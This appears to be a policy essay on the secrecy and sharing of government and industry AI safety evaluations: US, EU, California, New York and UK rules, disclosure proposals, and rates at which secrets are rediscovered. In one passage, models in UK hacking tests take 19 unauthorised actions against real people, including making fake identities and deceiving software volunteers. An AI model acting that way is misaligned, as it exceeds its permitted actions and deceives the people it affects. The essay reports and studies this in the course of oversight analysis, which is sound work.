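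The public had seen very few of CAISI's evaluations. Since taking its current form in 2025, the centre had published three full reports, all on Chinese models that anyone can download. The first, which NIST dates to September 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. In the second, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In the third, from 1 May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the centre had also published reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

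That makes five public reports, at most an eighth of the total. The share may be closer to a twentieth, because NIST's figure seems to cover only tests under the company agreements. The centre could download Chinese models without an agreement, so its reports on them may not belong in the count. The centre was therefore already keeping most of its findings about American models private before anyone told it to stop publishing.

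### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

The order required the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for telling the public.

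They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them simply as coming before its release. The government therefore sees the model first, the partners second and the public last.

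The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process. Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, a natural reading since the same process produces it. The order does not make the voluntary framework secret, or classify tests of capabilities other than hacking, such as helping with biological weapons. It expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent department only a consultative role. A week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The reason for the pause was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks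 or biological weapons. Some in the administration thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models they might otherwise have used.

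### What the centre published after the pause

The pause was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a cover date of 8 July but quotes the Chinese developer's market value as of 17 July, so it must have come out after the cover date. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model.

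Both reports contain a good deal about American models, which they use for comparison. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

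The reports also show how a government can publish a result without its most dangerous parts. CAISI described its biology test as a private set of sensitive questions that measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. It reported that GLM-5.2 answers more of these questions than American models do, but did not publish the questions.

Publishing even this much helps criminals choose which free model to download, because both reports state that the Chinese models' safeguards allow help with developing attacks. But a criminal could find this out in an afternoon by trying the model, whereas a business choosing software probably would not run the test.

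ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research. The centre, by then using the acronym CAISSI, still sought public comment on draft testing methods on 24 November, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such methods are useful to other testers but don't show what a particular model can do.

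### A framework for participants only

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, but the White House declined to say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that policymakers had expected to see the details because the order does not classify the framework. An official replied that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

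On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details, leaving other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access,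 and the company's own employees may have limited use of it. Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework.

If this is accurate, the last point leaves a gap in what the government learns. The framework would not bring in the Chinese models that CAISI tested in July. CAISI could study them only because their developers had released them publicly.

### The freedom-of-information suit

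Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The nonprofit sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out its complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them early, without disclosing any legal basis.

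The order disclaims any power to license models, so calling the review licensing overstates the government's legal authority, but the description is harder to dismiss in practice. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government put export controls on two new Anthropic models in June, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Developers who remember this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

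The first release came within two weeks of the lawsuit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the White House science office, almost entirely greyed out. They showed little more than that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records: the framework, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

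On 30 October, the White House refused to release any of the 30 AI framework records, totalling 60 pages, that officials had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the contents of the index that came with the refusal. Such an index describes each withheld record without revealing it, so that the requester and a court know what is in dispute.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
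|---|---|---|
| **The framework, dated 31 July** | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| **A draft executive order, dated 24 May** | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| **28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners** | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

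The earliest message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already clearing organisations for early access. The only record cited for the government's legal authority is a draft written before the president signed the order. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

The national security claim over the framework is surprising because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August a White House official had defended withholding the framework while speaking of unclassified things. Both positions can be right if the seven pages include some of the classified threshold, or if officials classified the document later. Officials can classify a document even after someone has requested it, but under stricter rules.

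The reason for keeping all seven pages secret is less clear. The Act requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and the government says there is nothing to separate. But the framework is supposed to cover matters such as non-disclosure terms and intellectual property protection, and it seems unlikely that every sentence about those would help an attacker. The exemption for internal deliberations might still apply, though it normally protects advice that officials receive before a decision, whereas companies are already expected to follow this document. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds when it reported the refusal on 6 November.

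### Reasons for secrecy, and objections

There are good reasons to classify parts of a hacking test. If the questions leak, developers can train on them, which makes the scores much less informative. CAISI keeps some of its tests private to prevent this, and one proved useful in July. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models in ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on a private programming test. Keeping a threshold secret also makes it harder to game, because a developer that knew the exact figure could aim to score just below it.

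Results can also be sensitive. If the NSA finds that one company's unreleased model is far better at hacking than any other, publishing the finding would show a foreign intelligence service which company to steal from.

These reasons apply to the questions, the exact threshold and some of the scores, but much less to the framework, which sets out what a company is agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in an X post, which Forlini quoted, that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the lawsuit, called the arrangement "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" in an email to Marcus and said openness would help catch mistakes.

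A small company training a closed model may not know whether the rules cover it. The order lets it ask the government, but it has to reveal an unfinished product to find out, whereas a company in the August meeting knows what it would be signing. According to Nolan, makers of downloadable models worry instead that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed ones. Others think the exclusion helps these makers by sparing them a review. Neither side can settle this without the text. Japan's patent office shows a possible compromise by publishing the broad fields in which it may impose secrecy.

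Outsiders also cannot check classified tests. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order does not specify how covered models will be determined, or how much of this the public will learn. The public reports show what such checking involves. CAISI disclosed that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up, and that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a particular prompt from its developer. The Kimi K3 report warns that its overall hacking estimate rests on one test of 41 tasks. It also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the test where CAISI's earlier report gave 21%. The difference is small and may have an innocent cause, but outsiders can ask about it because both reports are public.

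The same openness can expose a tester's mistakes. In July 2026, during hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and deceiving volunteers who maintain software. The models had internet access, and key safety filters were off. Nolan reported the episode because the institute disclosed it, along with its plans for new network controls and live monitoring. A classified programme could have the same accident, and the people affected might never learn who had contacted them. Congress or an inspector general could still investigate, but only if they knew something had happened.

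### When the developer cannot see the finding

A developer usually knows more about its model than the government does, but the government holds the dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, and much of it is too secret for an AI company's staff to read. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began working around this secrecy in 2024.

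Anthropic put a version of Claude into a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA staff could question it about matters they could not discuss outside. Anthropic could not freely read those conversations, and for privacy reasons it did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations. The two therefore could not pool their data to build a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

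NNSA and Anthropic agreed on a narrower exchange. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of general signs that a conversation may be about making a weapon rather than, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy, but kept the weapons knowledge behind the list to itself. Marina Favaro of Anthropic told *Wired* in October 2025 that the list was controlled but not classified, so ordinary engineers and other companies could use it. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on the list, and the two sides used them to test and adjust the classifier.

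When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. In its technical account, it reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. If both figures come from the same test, about three quarters of the prompts must have been concerning, because the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed would have to account for the entire 4% error rate.

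Real conversations differ greatly from that mixture, since very few people who ask Claude about nuclear physics want a bomb. If about 70 of 300 prompts were harmless, getting all 70 right would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, which would mean many false alarms among millions of users. Anthropic did find some false alarms in practice, when events in the Middle East led people to ask harmless questions about nuclear weapons, and it used a second check to identify them.

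The division of knowledge also makes the result hard to interpret. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told *Wired* that if Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result might show only that the model lacked the data, not that the testing was thorough. To rule this out, NNSA would need to know what Claude was trained on, and Anthropic would need to know what NNSA asked. Outsiders have neither piece of information. Still, the work led to a practical classifier, even though Anthropic cannot read the underlying finding in full. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

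### What developers have to tell governments

Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary participation. Laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' dangers, but allow them to withhold part of it from the public.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. Most leading Western developers have signed a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and includes evaluation results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless a national security law that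 binds the developer requires redactions.

The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code therefore separates the decision about whether to publish from the decision about whom to tell, as Byrne urged Anthropic to do.

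California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

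Keeping the unredacted original lets an investigator ask for it later. The explanation for a redaction is a limited version of the written case that Navaie wants for each restriction, but SB 53 sets no date for reconsidering the redaction and doesn't require an outsider to sign it.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally. Normally every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The state does not get the full report, as the AI Office does. The summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, the law under which NPR obtained the emails about the botulinum toxin. The exemption probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents the public from finding out whether a summary was alarming.

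New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have required developers to send their safety protocols to state officials and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

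Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and decides what to publish. It has said from the start that it would release only selected results and withhold proprietary information, security-sensitive information and details of its methods that could help someone game a test. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models identified by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's model had produced which result. It has since become more open, and the Kimi K3 report names the model and gives its scores.

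| | Who receives the findings | What the public sees | Who can challenge the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal framework** | The NSA and other agencies, then developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The order, but not the framework or the classified tests | Anyone, by suing for the records. The order itself gives nobody an enforceable right |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The AI Office, normally in full | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The AI Office can demand more. Others can request documents, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests |
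| **California SB 53** | The Office of Emergency Services, as summaries of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions explained | The Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act, from 2027** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | The Attorney General |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | The institute, by agreement | Selected results | Anyone can make a freedom-of-information request and appeal a refusal, but security and commercial exemptions apply |

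None of these arrangements gives an independent scientist the right to read a withheld finding and say publicly whether the secrecy is justified. The EU's arrangement comes closest to giving a regulator that power, because the AI Office sees both the full report and the published summary. California's Attorney General can compare a redacted document with its original only after deciding to investigate.

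Bills in Congress would change the federal arrangement most. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, "where it can be seen and questioned", as she put it in Nolan's report. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication *Transformer*, lists the act among three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules could continue alongside them. Moving the tests to a civilian department would not by itself make the results public, since CAISI was already in the Commerce Department when it kept most of its 40 evaluations private.

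## Proposals for passing AI findings to those who can act

A government testing centre may learn that a new AI model is dangerous, but hospitals, DNA-synthesis companies and electricity suppliers have to deal with the consequences. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) contains the most developed plan for warning such organisations privately. For the paper, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, think tanks and universities.

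### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

The plan adapts coordinated disclosure from software security to dual-use AI capabilities. In this plan, a dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that seriously threatens security or public safety, though it may also help defenders.

The finder of a capability might be the developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. Finders report to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, meaning those who can reduce the harm. They include government agencies, AI companies and outside organisations such as DNA-synthesis firms. The public hears about the capability only after defenders have had time to respond.

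O’Brien and colleagues designed the plan around four gaps they saw in 2024:

- Evaluation. Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which capabilities counted. The plan would give the government more capacity for testing but does not try to solve the scientific problem.
- Reporting. Companies feared that officials would leak their secrets. Finders also faced legal risks, since someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might be breaking the law.
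- Coordination. No US office had the job of collecting findings and distributing them. The Commerce Department received some test results under a 2023 executive order, but the order relied on a law that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry.
- Defence. Some dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own, did not clearly belong to any agency.

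A report would list the developer, the model, how sensitive the information is, and the results of every dual-use capability test. It would also describe the safeguards, the incident response plans, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture and its training data and techniques, because thieves could use them to build a competing model. The proposal called for penalties for false or missing reports. It estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies.

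They illustrate the plan with an imaginary case:

1. Partway through training a model, a leading AI company discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The company tells the coordinator, who informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security.
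4. Government agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in several kinds of infrastructure so that they can be fixed.
5. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but does little damage.

Anthropic came close to the first four steps with Project Glasswing in 2026, although Anthropic itself chose who received its Mythos model. The hypothetical defenders had a year, but the best downloadable models may be only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Open-source maintainers are still working through Anthropic's reports.

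### When there is no patch

A software flaw usually has a maintainer who can fix it, and the fix provides a natural date for publication. A dangerous AI capability may have no such maintainer or date. A developer can add safeguards to its own model or withdraw it, but it can't change a rival's model with the same ability or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, so more groups will be able to reproduce the capability.

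It can also be hard to say when a capability first appeared. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried that models would become dangerous through many small improvements, none of them large enough to prompt a report. They wanted continuous monitoring as well.

The comparison with software works better when the fix lies outside the model. In the paper's second hypothetical case, an AI tool designs dangerous proteins that DNA-screening software fails to recognise. Microsoft researchers later found a real weakness of this kind, and software updates largely fixed it. A new virus might have no comparable fix for years.

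O'Brien and colleagues do not set a publication date or say what would justify publication. Their stated goal is to give defenders "maximal time". They say success depends on malicious people either not knowing that the capability is available or being unable to get a model that has it. If the model itself might escape control, the developer must also have enough security to contain it.

These conditions suggest publishing a finding once attackers know about the capability and have a model that provides it, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed. The authors do not draw this conclusion. The other obvious time to publish is when a countermeasure is in widespread use. Recognizing either point requires judgment, and some attackers will learn of a capability long before others do. A coordinator trying to give defenders as much time as possible will also be reluctant to decide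 that time is up. A fixed date for reviewing each secret would help. The authors want deadlines for developers to report capabilities but propose none for telling the public.

### The seven recommendations since 2024

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement that the plan was meant to strengthen. The plan included voluntary reporting as a fallback in case something like this happened. Since then, companies and states have done more than Congress to carry out the plan's seven recommendations.

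| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **1. Congress appoints a coordinator and strengthens compulsory reporting** | Not met. Federal reporting is voluntary, though bills in Congress would create a regulator |
| **2. The president or Congress names a lead agency for each type of risk** | Partly met. A June 2026 executive order gives the National Security Agency a leading role on hacking, but does not cover biological weapons or loss of control |
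| **3. Congress funds the US AI Safety Institute to build up government testing** | Partly met, then weakened. The institute became CAISI, which tests models but had no permanent leader by November |
| **4. A standards body creates a common language for reporting capabilities and ranking their urgency** | Partly met by others. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and the STREAM standard cover reporting, but neither ranks findings by urgency |
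| **5. Developers set up a way for independent researchers to report capabilities** | Unclear. Some developers already accepted reports of security flaws in 2024 |
| **6. Developers write response plans and build links with defenders** | Partly met. Many developers have safety frameworks, though the authors wanted more specific plans |
| **7. Developers work with defenders to find capabilities that could help them** | Overtaken for software security, where companies went ahead without a coordinator |

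On the seventh, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee about Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme similar to Project Glasswing. The companies behind the two programmes had a commercial reason to help defenders, who are also their customers, but they have less reason to volunteer an alarming test result.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the six members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

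- vulnerabilities in AI models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or hacking, or acting autonomously.

The agreement also lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security. A company that learns what a rival's model can do may design a test or a safeguard in response, but may not use the information to make a more competitive product. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers who know that something is possible cannot forget it when they return to other work.

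Outsiders know little about how much the companies share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. Its examples included security vulnerabilities, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety procedures, but no particular dangerous capability. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but it did not describe them or say how often members had shared anything.

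*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the companies enforce it.

*Frontier Model Forum*, an online article citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. Meserole argued that such copying is also a safety problem, because a model trained on another model's answers can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. Sharing these methods serves both the public and the companies' commercial interests, so it provides little evidence about whether a company would share a finding that hurt its own business.

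The Forum plans to test sharing with other AI developers and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. For now, a developer outside the six may have a model with the same dangerous capability but not receive the warning.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes companies wary of telling rivals about unreleased products, because sharing this information can help companies avoid competing. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust problems. O'Brien and colleagues suggested similar guidance for AI, but warned that AI was a harder case. A description of an attacker's methods has little commercial value, whereas learning that a rival's unfinished model has a powerful new ability could change a company's plans.

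The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law. Meserole nevertheless asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export-control law. Export controls obstructed private sharing of the bird flu papers in 2012.

The question became much more contentious in September, when AI companies began to discuss slowing down together. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they based their complaint on the companies' public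 statements, including those by Amodei and Altman.

The companies found little support for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported the administration's view that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries had a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

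These objections mainly concern agreements between companies to slow down. They are much weaker against one company telling another how criminals are bypassing its safeguards, because neither has to delay a product. Some of the experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter would suit the Forum's agreement well because the agreement's categories and permitted uses are already in writing. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

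### Results with and without safeguards

The Forum's agreement lets each company decide what to share. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes requiring developers to give approved government bodies two sets of evaluation results for each model, one from a version that does not refuse requests and one from the version with its safeguards in place.

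The first test estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The second shows how well those safeguards work, though testers can never try every way around them. A regulator who sees only that a model refuses every dangerous request cannot tell whether it could have helped without its safeguards. If it could not, even releasing it for download is probably safe. If it could have helped a great deal, the developer might still offer it through its own servers, but would have to guard the underlying model closely.

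A finding that a model answers dangerous questions can be just as misleading, because the model may be harmless if its answers are useless. The developer still needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed published reports, they found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused but did not report how the finished models performed. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 and did not specify which version it had tested.

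The proposal would still require some public reporting, at minimum whether a model had crossed a defined danger threshold. The government would receive the detailed methods and results when publishing them would be unsafe. This division is sensible because the public needs to know how serious the risk is more than it needs the test questions. But the government would still have to warn the people who can act on the results, which is the job O'Brien and colleagues gave to the coordinator.

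### Graded access for outside evaluators

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* deals with an earlier step, helping outside evaluators make and check findings. The EU's code of practice says evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not explain exactly what that means. The paper proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

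| Level | Access to the model | Access to the company's own test results | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ask it questions, with safeguards on or off, and read its reasoning | Statements about the results, including any conflicts | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| **2** | Train it further on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Detailed methods | A large jump in ability |
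| **3** | Examine and change its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the outcome |

The first two levels call for at least 20 working days, and the third for more. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That is too little time to study extra documents properly, so providing them would be of limited use.

With deeper access, evaluators could leak more information that is hazardous or commercially valuable. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. The paper recommends temporary accounts, records of which files people open and, if necessary, reading rooms at the company. According to the paper, developers could already offer the second level of model access safely. In January 2026 it found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed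 model with third-level access.

### Who should hold the findings

O'Brien and colleagues want the government to hold reports of dangerous capabilities, because the reports affect national security and need strong protection. If that proves impossible, they would accept an independent body like CERT/CC, which might not need a new law and could hire staff more easily. Bowen and colleagues also want the government to hold the reports, and would make reporting compulsory. With graded access, the developer remains the holder and decides how much each evaluator may see.

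Meserole told Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, which conflicts with the call for a new coordinator. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the largest developers were planning another industry body, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

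The Forum is a good place for six companies to exchange methods of bypassing safeguards, since they can fix their own models quickly. It is poorly suited to handling findings that would embarrass a member or that an electricity supplier needs to know about. The companies fund the Forum and choose what to share, so it lacks the impartiality that O'Brien and colleagues wanted in a coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted a protected route for company employees to report findings that their employer had kept quiet.

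A government office would be more independent of the developers, but it might keep too much to itself, as the US government did with its testing framework in 2026. A law creating a coordinator would therefore need to require, not just allow, it to warn defenders, including those outside government.

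## How long a withheld finding stays secret

A coordinator who privately warns hospitals and electricity suppliers about a withheld finding has to finish before it becomes known. Someone else may make the same discovery, someone who holds the finding may leak it or have it stolen, or outsiders may work it out from what has been left out. The best figures on rediscovery come from software, where people record who found a flaw and when.

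### Two counts of rediscovery

In 2017 two American teams measured how often a second party finds a software flaw that someone already knows about. The US government was then debating how many flaws its agencies should keep secret for spying, and a flaw is safer to keep secret if nobody else is likely to find it.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the private stock of a group that develops exploits, meaning code that attacks through a flaw. The group had 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and about 40% of them became public in that time. An organisation with such a stock would probably remove these regularly, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share that became public over shorter periods. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

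*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. For 340 of these, or 12.7%, at least two parties had independently reported the same flaw. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Those are the revised figures, from October 2017. The July version, which is still widely quoted, put rediscovery at 15 to 20% a year, but some of the duplicate reports it counted came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. The revision also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might explain up to a third of the unpatched flaws detected in attacks each year.

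If a constant share q of secrets is lost each year, half of them are gone after ln 2 / −ln(1 − q) years.

| Source of the rate | Lost each year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| **RAND, median year** | 5.76% | 11.7 years |
| **Herr and colleagues, Chrome** | 10.8% | 6.1 years |
| **Herr and colleagues, all records** | 12.7% | 5.1 years |
| **Herr and colleagues, July version** | 15 to 20% | 3.1 to 4.3 years |
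| **Herr and colleagues, Android** | 21.9% | 2.8 years |

The two teams counted different things. The flaws RAND studied came from specialists who wanted them for attacks, and RAND counted a flaw as lost only when it became public. Herr's team studied programs that many people were searching for flaws, often for rewards, and counted flaws that were reported to the maker a second time. If a flaw is easy to find, people are likely to report it more than once.

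The gap is also smaller than it looks. RAND's yearly losses varied widely, and its 5.76% comes from a stock that included flaws of unknown status and flaws that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code. Using only the 127 exploits that were either still secret or already public, Ablon and Bogart estimated a median life of 5.07 years and an average of 6.9. At a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years means losing about 13.5% a year, which is close to Herr's figure. This second estimate may be too short because it leaves out flaws that survived undetected until a rewrite, but a half-life of 12 years is still at the optimistic end of RAND's evidence.

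The rate isn't constant either. A quarter of the exploits RAND studied lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month of the first, but only 10.2% within a year. Part of that levelling off is an artefact, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out.

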